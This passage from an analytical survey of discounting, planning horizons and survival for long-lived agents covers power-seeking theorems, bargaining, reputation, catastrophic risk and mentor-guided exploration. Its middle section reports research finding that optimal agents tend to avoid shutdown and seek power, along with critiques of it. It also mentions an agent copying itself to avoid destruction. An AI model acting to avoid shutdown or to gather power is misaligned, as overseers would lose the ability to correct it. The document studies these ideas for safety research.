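An agent that waits gives up 6 units a year for ten years, or 60 in all. In a fifth of cases it then keeps the valley and earns 4 units a year more than the dam would have brought in, an average gain of 0.8 units a year across all cases. At that rate, it needs 75 years after the tests to make up the 60 units. An agent that doesn't discount should therefore build now unless it has more than 85 years left. For an agent with a constant discount factor, waiting becomes worthwhile at an effective horizon of about 80 years.

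The option is valuable only because the dam is permanent. If the agent could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, it would build immediately, run the tests and change its mind if necessary. The argument also depends on the agent being able to learn by waiting. If it could find out what a dam earns only by building one, the same reasoning would favour building a small dam soon. Refusing to build may also close off a choice, for example if the engineers who could do the work are about to retire.

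### Whether most goals favour keeping options open

The owner of the valley keeps its options open because it doesn't know which one will turn out best. An agent that knows what it wants may still keep its options open, because options are useful for so many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their setting, the agent knows its goal, and an observer who doesn't know that goal wants to predict what the agent will do.

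The agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. A terminal state, such as death or being switched off, is one it can never leave. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best reward per step that the agent could obtain from there:

Power(s) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

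V*(s) is the largest discounted sum of rewards available from s. R(s), the reward for being in s now, is subtracted because the agent can no longer affect it. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives only that state's reward. If the agent can instead choose which of two states to stay in forever, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With 99 states to choose from, power rises to 0.99.

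In the theorem, "most" means most of the ways of rearranging any given reward function's rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three endings: the player is killed by a ghost, survives and eats a cherry, or survives and eats an apple. Suppose the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth the most in only two of the six possible orders, so the player should avoid the ghost in the other four.

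Turner and colleagues prove two main versions of the result. One holds for every discount factor, but it requires the futures available after one action to include an exact copy of those available after the other action, with the same timing, and few environments satisfy this. The other version covers agents that maximise their average reward per step over the long run, without discounting. The time such an agent takes to reach a good state doesn't affect its long-run average, so the copy only has to match the states or cycles in which the agent can end up. Many more environments satisfy this condition.

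An agent's patience can determine which way it should go at a fork. Suppose one end state lies just to the left, and three lie to the right, ten steps further away. The four end states give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units per step in some order, and the agent gets no reward on the way. It should go right if the best state there, discounted for the ten extra steps, is worth more than the one on the left.

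| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Share of orders in which the agent should go right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3/4 |

An impatient agent goes left under most orders, even though the left has only one end state. At γ = 0.99, the agent chooses the side with three-quarters of the end states under three-quarters of the orders, as it would if it didn't discount.

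The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and always acts optimally. It also establishes only where an agent ends up, not which route it takes. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They prove that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid being shut down when shutdown is one terminal state among many possible endings. They only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

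In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) connects power to resources more directly and doesn't assume that an agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries available to it, where a lottery gives the probabilities of different outcomes. If one position offers all of another's lotteries and some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer the position with more lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, practically every agent prefers the position with the larger set and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

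Survival usually expands the set of outcomes an agent can bring about, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly what would have happened if it had died. Free information never shrinks this set because the agent can ignore it, as in Good's theorem. Money and energy may expand the set in ways that help with every possible goal, though Tarsney admits that this is quite idealised, since few resources are that widely useful.

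A direction that offers more options isn't always more popular. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes A, B and C with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose either chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 for the same outcomes. An agent that prefers A to B goes up, and one that prefers B to A goes down, so the two directions are equally popular. Only agents that would have gone down anyway use the extra option.

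Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that an observer often can't rank such choices by how much power they give the agent without knowing something about the agent's goals. He thinks the tendency to seek power is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### What the count says about actual agents

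In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that counting rearranged reward functions reveals little about how an actual agent will behave. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him rob her, but his upbringing and capacity to learn made his actual values much more likely than the reverse. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

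In another example, he criticises the theorem's way of counting states. Suppose designers replace an agent's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. There it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make agents safe just by offering it to them. If that seems too easy, because a sensible agent would see little difference between one dream and another, then we can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either.

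Thorstad mainly criticizes the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He points out that an agent can find power useful without seeking it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues define power as just the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek that kind of power to save the whales.

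Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. How designers choose goals and how training shapes them are empirical questions that their theorem doesn't address.

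Turner and Tadepalli answer a different objection, that no real agent is optimal. They show that the same counting result holds for any decision process that is "retargetable", meaning that rearranging its settings can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set can be rearranged in n distinct ways that lead to the larger, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. A process that learns the rewards of five actions by trial and error is retargetable, as is one that picks at random, but one that always takes the same action whatever its settings is not. The result is still a count of settings, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's main objection. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that the reward function used to train an agent may not describe the goals that the agent ends up with.

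Tarsney knew an earlier version of Thorstad's argument and defends only a limited claim. His random agent represents an observer's ignorance, so his results describe what to expect from an agent when we know nothing else about it. They are a reasonable starting point, but evidence about the agent's goals can quickly outweigh them. A man who wants only to grow old in his own village gains nothing from the option of living in a thousand others, however long he expects to live. Likewise, Dreamland's many states add nothing for an agent whose goals lie outside it.

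These objections weaken the theorem's claim about patience less. For a given goal, a longer horizon makes an agent more willing to take a slow route to something it values more, as at the fork. Whether that route gives the agent more options or resources along the way depends on the goal.

### Bargaining and reputation

Patience can also change how others treat an agent. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Ariel Rubinstein analysed two people who have to agree on how to divide a sum of money. One proposes a division. If the other refuses, she makes her own proposal one step later, and they take turns until they agree. Each knows how patient the other is.

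Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.99 and Ben has one of 0.9. Let a be the share Ann keeps when she proposes, and b the share Ben keeps when he does. Ann has to offer Ben just enough that he won't wait for his own turn, so 1 − a = 0.9b. Ben has to do the same for Ann, so 1 − b = 0.99a. Solving the two equations gives

a = (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92

Ann gets 92 per cent if she goes first and about 91 per cent if Ben does. They agree immediately, so she never has to wait. She does so well because they both know that a delay would hurt Ben far more than it would hurt her.

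The split depends on how patient each is compared with the other. If both had a discount factor of 0.99, the first to propose would get 50.25 per cent. If Ann's and Ben's horizons both became ten times as long, her share would stay at about 91 per cent. A long-lived agent therefore has an advantage over short-lived ones but gains nothing from its long life when it bargains with its equals. It also loses the advantage if it can't show that it is patient, because a short-lived agent like Ben would have good reason to pretend to be patient too.

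An agent that will meet many others can also invest in a reputation. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine analysed this in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and can see its past actions.

Imagine a workshop that serves one new customer a day. The customer orders either an expensive piece or a cheap one, without knowing whether the workshop will do careful or careless work that day. The expensive piece is worth buying only if careful work is at least as likely as careless. The workshop earns the following amounts:

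| | Expensive piece | Cheap piece |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 2 | 0 |
| Careless work | 3 | 1 |

On any single day, careless work earns 1 unit more than careful work, whatever the customer orders. A workshop that cared only about today would therefore always be careless. Customers would expect this and order cheap pieces, so the workshop would earn 1 unit a day.

Suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that this workshop is always careful. A customer orders a cheap piece only if they think careful work is less than 50 per cent likely. If the work is careful anyway, the chance that the workshop is always careful at least doubles, because such a workshop was certain to produce careful work. Six doublings take the chance from 1 to 64 per cent. A workshop that is always careful therefore receives at most six cheap orders, and after that every customer orders the expensive piece.

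In the worst case, those orders come first and the workshop earns nothing for six days, then 2 units a day. That is worth more than 1 unit a day from the start if γ⁶ is greater than 1/2, which requires an effective horizon of more than about 9.2 days. At γ = 0.99 the plan is worth as much as a steady 1.88 units a day, and at γ = 0.999 as much as 1.99. The number of days needed to build the reputation doesn't depend on patience, so a patient workshop goes without earnings for as long as an impatient one but gives more weight to what it earns afterwards. Fudenberg and Levine proved more generally that a sufficiently patient player can secure almost as much as if it could bind itself in advance to its best course of action.

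Their result requires that later players can see what the patient player did. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed that if customers see only noisy evidence of past work, a workshop that isn't really reliable can't keep a reputation for reliability forever. It is tempted to cut corners now and then, when bad luck could explain a poor result, and customers eventually work out what kind of workshop it is.

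Schwartz lists reliable cooperation among the advantages of a perpetual corporation, and the workshop shows why a long future could make a business more trustworthy. But customers have to believe that whoever decides how carefully to work today also cares about later days, and a manager who retires next month may prefer the extra unit.

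## Risks that could end a long life

A patient agent loses more by dying than an impatient one, because it gives more weight to the rewards it would miss. It should therefore be more cautious about taking risks for a temporary benefit. If the benefit lasts, a longer future increases both the gain and the loss, and the agent may have reason to accept more risk.

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step and has an effective horizon of H steps, so its future is worth H units. It can earn one extra unit today by taking a risk that, with probability q, destroys it before it collects anything. Taking the risk is worth (1 − q)(H + 1) and declining is worth H, so the agent should accept only if q is below 1/(H + 1), or roughly 1/H.

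The agent could instead run a trial that loses 0.4 units today and has a one in ten chance of adding 0.5 units to every later step. If it survives, the trial adds 0.05(H − 1) − 0.4 units to its future on average. These are the highest risks of destruction it should accept:

| Effective horizon (steps) | For one extra unit today | For the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.4% |
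| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.7% |

With a horizon of 10 steps, the agent barely gains more from even a perfectly safe trial than it gives up to run it, so it can accept very little risk. With a horizon of 1,000, the trial makes the future about 5 per cent more valuable, so the agent can accept a risk of nearly 5 per cent of losing that future. Lengthening the horizon further hardly changes the acceptable risk, because the gain and the loss then grow in proportion.

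How cautious an agent should be also depends on whether its prospects are good. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) models an agent whose wealth rises or falls with each choice, and who is permanently ruined if that wealth reaches zero. In one case, the safe choice adds 1 unit, while the risky choice has a 65 per cent chance of adding 24 units and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The agent should still choose the safe option whenever a single loss could ruin it.

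In another case, the safe choice loses 16 units, and the risky one loses 18 on average but has a 40 per cent chance of gaining 30. When the agent has 16 units or fewer, the safe choice ruins it at once, so it should gamble. Chen tested 69 declining cases and found that gambling was best near ruin in all of them. The agent has the same discount factor in both examples, so patience alone doesn't make it careful.

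### Risks taken many times

A risk that is worth taking once may be too large to take repeatedly. In the world that changes every 20 steps, an agent ran about 5,000 trials in 100,000 steps. If each trial had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving all of them would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

Those trials brought only temporary benefits, with a net gain of about half a unit each. An agent with an effective horizon of 100,000 steps would risk a future worth about 50,000 units in each trial, so it should accept a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 each time. At that rate, it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving all 5,000 trials.

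An agent that faces a constant risk of death, however small, will eventually die. If the risk falls fast enough, the agent can have a good chance of living for ever. For example, if the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and halves in every century after that, the total risk of death never exceeds 2 per cent.

Leike's simple bandit strategy explores with probability 1/t at step t. Exploration becomes rarer, but the total number of explorations still grows without limit, so if each one has the same small chance of killing the agent, the agent is certain to die eventually. With a 0.1 per cent risk per exploration, though, it has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the first billion steps.

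### Agents that try everything

An agent often doesn't know how dangerous an action is, and can find out only by trying it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One gives the agent 1 unit of reward at every step, and the other moves it into a trap where it never gets any reward again. If the agent can't tell which is which beforehand, no method of learning can help it, because it can't recover from a wrong choice.

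Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the task restarts regularly. Others judge an agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. Kosoy points out that learning methods designed to do well by such standards in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Asymptotic optimality is one of these standards. It measures the value of a policy as the discounted average of its future rewards, each between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between its policy's value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. A weaker version requires only that the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero. An agent in a trap meets the standard, since nothing it could do there would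 be any better.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that under an assumption called No Heaven, any agent with the strong guarantee will, with probability 1, either die or become incapacitated. The assumption is that nothing the agent can do in its actual environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever.

The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. An agent that keeps passing a high cliff and never jumps has seen nothing that rules out a second environment, identical except that jumping brings maximal rewards forever. In that environment, the agent would miss a far better future every time it walked past, so its value would never approach the best available. Its guarantee covers both environments, so it has to jump.

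If the agent survives the first jump, the same reasoning applies to a second, because in a third environment only the second jump brings the reward. The agent must therefore repeat every possible plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps returning. If a plan has at least a fixed chance ε of killing the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1−ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The argument needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already gets nearly maximal rewards would lose almost nothing by ignoring the cliff.

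The agent can escape death only if its opportunities to destroy itself run out, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent would have to lose a great deal of ability for this to happen, and note that a patient in a mental hospital can use even a pen to kill herself. But their definition also covers agents that have lost nothing they care about. An agent that kept adding backup copies of itself might eventually have no plan of any fixed length with more than a negligible chance of destroying them all, and it would then count as incapacitated.

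The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the agent will die, and an event with probability 1 may be very distant, as the example of exploring with probability 1/t shows. Still, asymptotic optimality is not an unusually demanding standard. An agent can make any number of permanent mistakes and still meet it, but it must keep taking deadly risks to do so.

As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An ideal Bayesian agent, which weighs each possibility by its probability, can also decide not to try. It can stop exploring when the likely gain is too small, because it doesn't have to do well in every conceivable environment.

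Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose discount factor is 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. At first the agent thinks there is a one in four chance that the second action already gives a reward, so it should test that action. If a test at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Testing again would give the agent an average of at most 0.46 per step, less than the certain 0.5, so it never tests again.

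If the second action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will never find out. A more patient agent would keep testing for longer, but it too would stop for good if a test failed after it had lived for about as many steps as its effective horizon. It isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues think giving up like this is reasonable when exploring is dangerous.

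### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Children face dangers they don't understand, and their parents try to let them make only mistakes they can recover from. Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for artificial agents. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. It is more likely to let a mentor choose its next actions when it expects to learn a lot, and when it doesn't defer to the mentor, it does whatever seems best. They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided its effective horizon stays bounded.

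Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares containing traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7 per cent of steps and did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. The test favoured Mentee because its mentor already knew about every danger. The proof doesn't guarantee that Mentee is entirely safe, since it could still walk into a trap while doing what it wrongly thinks is best.

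Kosoy had already shown how often an agent would need to ask a mentor for help, assuming that the mentor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, and that there are only finitely many possible environments. As the agent's effective horizon H grows, the number of requests grows roughly as H^(1/4), and the agent's total loss compared with the best policy grows no faster than H^(3/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the agent needs only about ten times as much help, and the bound on its loss per step of horizon falls to a tenth.

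A real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows infinitely many situations and assumes that a mentor's advice about one remains roughly right in similar ones. The agent asks the mentor for help when a situation is too unlike those it has asked about before. The paper builds on *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which studied only safety. It proves that the agent's average reward also approaches the mentor's as the agent's life gets longer.

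The agent may still need a lot of help. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the limit on requests for help grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over a life of T steps. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 requests when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't ready for practical use.

Caution can also rule out good surprises. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst it considers plausible. Its designers can make it as likely as they choose that the agent never causes a new kind of event, and the agent still does at least as well as its mentor. But it avoids new kinds of good events too, which could be a serious disadvantage over ten thousand years.

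An agent without a mentor may have the option of doing nothing when it is unsure. *Learning When Not to Learn* describes a method where the agent acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting where experience has shown that acting does harm. The method fails if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent then has no safe way to learn.

The agent that asks for help applies a stricter test of familiarity if it expects to live longer, because any mistake could end its life and it will have more chances to make one. A longer life has the opposite effect on the agent that can choose to do nothing. That agent acts in a wider range of situations, because its mistakes lose reward without ending its life, and it has more time to make up for them.

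### Hazards the agent can change

Dewanto and Gallagher warn that interpreting the discount factor as a probability of survival may be wrong if the agent's actions change its risk of death. Plaut and colleagues use a more general formula, in which each action has its own probability of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's chance of surviving T steps is the product of those probabilities.

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step and has a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step if it spends nothing on safety. It can spend a fixed share x of its income on safety, and each tenth of its income spent this way halves the risk. The chance of dying at each step is then h = 0.01 × 2^(−10x). If the agent has no other reason to discount, its future is worth the income it has left per step after safety spending multiplied by its expected life, or (1 − x)/h.

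With no spending on safety, the future is worth 100 units. The best plan is to spend 86 per cent, which leaves only 0.14 units per step but raises expected life from 100 steps to about 37,700. The future is then worth about 5,400 units. The best share is lower if the agent also discounts for other reasons:

| Other discounting per step | Best share to spend on safety | Expected life (steps) |
|---|---|---|
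| 1% | 21% | 440 |
| 0.1% | 47% | 2,650 |
| none | 86% | 37,700 |

All three agents have the same opportunities, and the more patient ones use them to live longer. An observer who saw that longer-lived agents were more patient might wrongly conclude that long life had made them patient.

A discount factor of 0.99 would correctly describe the agent's chances of survival before it spends anything on safety. But if the agent plans with that factor fixed, it will never buy safety, because the spending reduces its income and appears to bring nothing in return. Updating the factor to match the agent's longer life doesn't solve the problem. An agent that already spends 86 per cent of its income on safety has a factor of about 0.99997. If it treats that factor as fixed, it will stop spending and expect to live just as long.

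Designers can avoid this error by including death in the agent's model as a terminal state with no rewards. The agent can then calculate how each action affects its chance of dying, and the discount factor only has to cover other reasons for discounting.

The exact shares depend on how well safety spending works. An agent that needs most of its income to live on couldn't spend 86 per cent on safety. Some dangers may also be impossible to reduce. If 0.1 per cent of agents died at each step from causes that no spending could prevent, the best share would be 47 per cent, the same as with 0.1 per cent of other discounting.

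### The lifespan dilemma

Suppose an agent can repeatedly double its remaining life by accepting a 0.1 per cent risk of immediate death. Each time it accepts, it almost doubles its expected remaining years. If it values every year equally, it should accept every time, but after accepting 5,000 times it will almost certainly be dead.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a more extreme version from an argument by Wei Dai. In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky compare two options. The first will probably give the agent a life of 10^(10^10) years. The second means almost certain death, with a chance of perhaps 1 in 10^1000 of an unimaginably longer life. The first seems better however long a life the second offers, but a series of small trades that each seem worth taking can lead from the first to the second. If each trade lowers the chance of survival by one part in a million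 and makes the promised life vastly longer, about 2.3 billion trades are enough.

An agent that accepts every trade but prefers the first option to the last has circular preferences. It would give something up to return to the first option, and then start trading again. To avoid this, it must either refuse a trade that looks good or accept the last option, which means almost certain death.

The dilemma requires the value of a life to have no upper limit, so that some longer life can always make up for a slightly smaller chance of living it. Extra years can matter less and less to the agent, but the lifespans on offer then have to grow faster.

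One response is to accept almost certain death as the right choice and say that we are reluctant because we fail to grasp very large numbers. In practice, an agent would have good reason to doubt such offers, and more reason the more they promised. That may justify refusing them all, but the dilemma is about what the agent should do if it knows that the offers are genuine.

steven0461 and Yudkowsky think that an agent that refuses must either give up maximising expected utility or put an upper limit on how valuable a life can be. The first approach needs a rule to replace expected utility, and simple ones don't work well. If the agent ignores any change in probability as small as one in a million, every trade looks free. If it ignores any chance of survival below one in a billion, it will still make about 20 million trades before it stops, and by then it is almost certain to die.

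Ordinary discounting stops the trades by limiting how much a life can be worth. With γ = 0.999 and a reward of 1 per step, even an endless life is worth only 1,000 units. A life of about 13,800 steps already has all but a millionth of that value, so no longer life can justify another one-in-a-million risk. The agent would refuse that risk even if taking it would extend its life from 14,000 steps to ten billion.

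## Fixed discount rates and horizons that lengthen with age

A constant discount factor fixes how far ahead an agent looks, however long it lives. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004 per cent of its weight, so the agent would rather have 1 unit now than 20,000 units then. It would make the same choice after living for a million steps. Raising γ to 0.9999 extends the horizon but still leaves it fixed, and a reward 100,000 steps away gets about as little weight as one 1,000 steps away did before. Hutter objects that for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses, for example, but not for chess.

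The objection does not apply if γ reflects a known, constant risk of ending. An agent with a 1 per cent risk per step has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so it is right to ignore what happens then. But a designer often has to choose γ without knowing how long the agent will last or which tasks it will face.

### Weights tied to age

Hutter's alternative weights a reward by the step of the agent's life at which it arrives, instead of by its delay. A reward at step k gets the weight 1/(k(k+1)), which is 1/2 at the first step, 1/6 at the second and 1/12 at the third. Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k. The weights from step 2k onwards add up to half of that, so the half-weight horizon at step k is k steps.

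| Age (steps) | Half-weight horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps later, relative to one now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0002% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 83% |

This agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. Hutter remarks that people aged k seem to plan for perhaps the next k years at most, though he offers no data. He also reports that such an agent eventually finds the best option in a bandit problem, whereas an agent with a fixed γ can stay with a worse one forever.

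The weight of step k+1 is k/(k+2) times the weight of step k. This ratio rises from 1/3 at the first step to 0.98 at step 100, so the weights aren't exponential. The agent still keeps to its plans. Suppose that at step 1 it can choose between 10 units at step 11 and 15 units at step 12. The weights of those steps are 1/132 and 1/156, so the rewards are worth 0.076 and 0.096, and it plans to wait for the 15. The weights haven't changed when it reaches step 11, so it still waits.

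A second agent uses the same list of weights but restarts it at every step, so the weights depend on delay. At step 1 it makes the same plan as the first agent. But at step 11, the 10 units have a weight of 1/2 and the 15 units a weight of 1/6, so it takes the 10 instead.

The best-known weights of this second kind are hyperbolic, giving a reward d days away the weight 1/(1+κd), where a larger κ means less patience. The weights that Gabaix and Laibson derived from noisy forecasts have this form. A person with κ = 0.2 prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites this as a preference many people express.

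### The general condition for keeping to a plan

Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a different list of discount weights at every age. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if each later list multiplies the original weights for the remaining dates by a single number.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change how plans compare, so an agent that meets the condition never has a reason to change its mind. The condition is also necessary. If the relative weight of two dates changes as the agent gets older, someone could offer it a choice between a reward at one date and a reward at the other, sized so that it prefers one now and will prefer the other later.

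Strotz's results follow as special cases. If weights depend only on delay, tomorrow's list of weights is today's list shifted by one step, and the shifted list is a multiple of today's only if the weights are exponential. Weights attached to calendar dates always meet the condition, because they do not change as time passes.

An agent that breaks the condition can end up with no reward at all. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If the agent counts only rewards at the present step and the next, waiting one more step always looks slightly better. It plans to collect at the next step, postpones again when that step arrives, and never collects anything. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would collect 3/4 at the third step.

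Small inconsistencies do much less harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, judged by the agent's original weights, is limited by the total difference between its lists of weights. A rounding error in γ therefore does little harm, and an agent can ignore everything beyond a sufficiently distant date with little loss.

An agent that knows it is inconsistent can choose the best plan it will actually follow, as Strotz suggested. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such plan exists in their setting, but there may be several. The agent that sees two steps ahead could settle on collecting only at odd-numbered steps, which brings it 1/2, or only at even-numbered steps, which brings it 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights.

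### What survival reveals about risk

Consistency permits a lengthening horizon but gives an agent no reason to adopt one. An agent that doesn't know its own hazard rate does have a reason. Suppose it is equally likely to be fragile, with a 10 per cent chance of ending at each step, or sturdy, with a 0.1 per cent chance. At first, its estimated chance of ending at the next step is about 5 per cent. If it survives 50 steps, the probability that it is fragile falls to about 0.5 per cent, and its estimated chance of ending at the next step falls to about 0.15 per cent. The estimate falls because survival is good evidence that the agent is sturdy, although its actual hazard rate hasn't changed.

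Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this idea to explain why people and animals don't seem to discount exponentially. Their choices look more like responses to a hazard that falls with delay than to a known, constant one. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that an agent unsure of the hazard should average the exponential weights for all the possible rates, counting each in proportion to the probability that its rate is the true one. At long delays, the average comes mainly from the low rates, because the weights for high rates have shrunk to almost nothing.

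A gamma distribution makes the calculation simple. It is a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with a shape a and a rate b, and its mean is a/b. If the agent's beliefs about its hazard rate have this form, its chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = (b/(b+t))ᵃ

*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) shows that after the agent survives to t, its beliefs about the hazard are still a gamma distribution with shape a, but with rate b+t. Its estimate of the hazard is therefore a/(b+t). If a is greater than 1, its expected remaining life is (b+t)/(a−1), which grows with age. If a is 1 or less, its expected remaining life is infinite.

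With a = 2 and b = 100, for example, an agent starts with an estimated hazard of 2 per cent per step and an expected life of 100 steps. A hazard known to be 2 per cent would give an expected life of only 50 steps, but the possibility of a much lower hazard raises the average. After the agent has survived 900 steps, its estimate has fallen to 0.2 per cent and it expects to live another 1,000 steps.

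When a = 1, the survival chance is 1/(1 + t/b), which is the hyperbolic formula. Hutter's weights can come from the same kind of uncertainty. If an agent has a fixed but unknown chance p of ending at each step, and its initial probability density for p is proportional to p, then its chance of reaching step k is 2/(k(k+1)), twice Hutter's weight for that step.

### Falling impatience without changes of mind

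An agent that updates on having survived so far keeps to its plans. At age t, its chance of reaching a later date s is S(s)/S(t), so the original weight of every later date is divided by the same number, S(t). This meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistent planning. Halevy proves that if the agent also has a pure time preference that depends only on delay, that preference must be exponential for the agent to keep to its plans, but the hazard can follow any pattern.

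People who prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, and $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, may therefore be consistent. Suppose a woman thinks 15 per cent of promises will not be kept. She takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the promise is worth only $93.50 to her. If both payments are a month away, both depend on the promise, so she prefers the larger one. When the $100 becomes available after 30 days, she knows the promise was genuine, so she still waits one more day for the $110.

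Halevy points out that in all the experiments he knew of, people answered both questions on the same day. Such experiments can't distinguish someone who would change her mind from someone who would have learned to trust the promise. He also cites a 1956 study by Alvin Mahrer that found children chose delayed rewards more often when they had more reason to trust the person making the promise. But an unknown hazard can't explain why a person actually reverses her choice between the same two payments after waiting a month and learning that the promise is good.

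It is also a doubtful explanation for how people respond to their own mortality, because human bodies wear out. Halevy considers people whose hazard grows exponentially with age at a rate c, from an unknown starting level. Surviving suggests that the starting level was low, but ageing raises the hazard. The first effect outweighs the second only if cb is less than 1. In adults, the risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so c is about 0.087 and b would have to be less than about 11.5 years. With a = 1, a person would have to begin adult life expecting a yearly risk of death above 8.7 per cent, when the actual risk is a small fraction of 1 per cent. A far smaller a would fit the actual risk, but only if people thought that nearly everyone was almost immune to death and a few were extremely frail. The argument for lengthening horizons works better for promises, and for agents that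 don't wear out.

### Declining discount rates in economics

Economists reach a similar result when they don't know which discount rate is right. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), Martin Weitzman argued that they should average the weights that the possible rates imply, not the rates themselves. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, the average weight corresponds to a rate of 2.8 per cent for a benefit in 10 years, 1.7 per cent for one in 100 years and 1.2 per cent for one in 400 years. At 5 per cent, a benefit in 400 years has almost no weight, so the average weight comes almost entirely from the 1 per cent rate.

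Weitzman later asked more than 2,000 economists which rate they would use for long-term projects such as slowing climate change. He published the results in *Gamma Discounting* (2001). The answers averaged about 4 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and he fitted a gamma distribution to them. Under that distribution, the rate falls from 4 per cent for the coming year to about 1.2 per cent for a year a century away.

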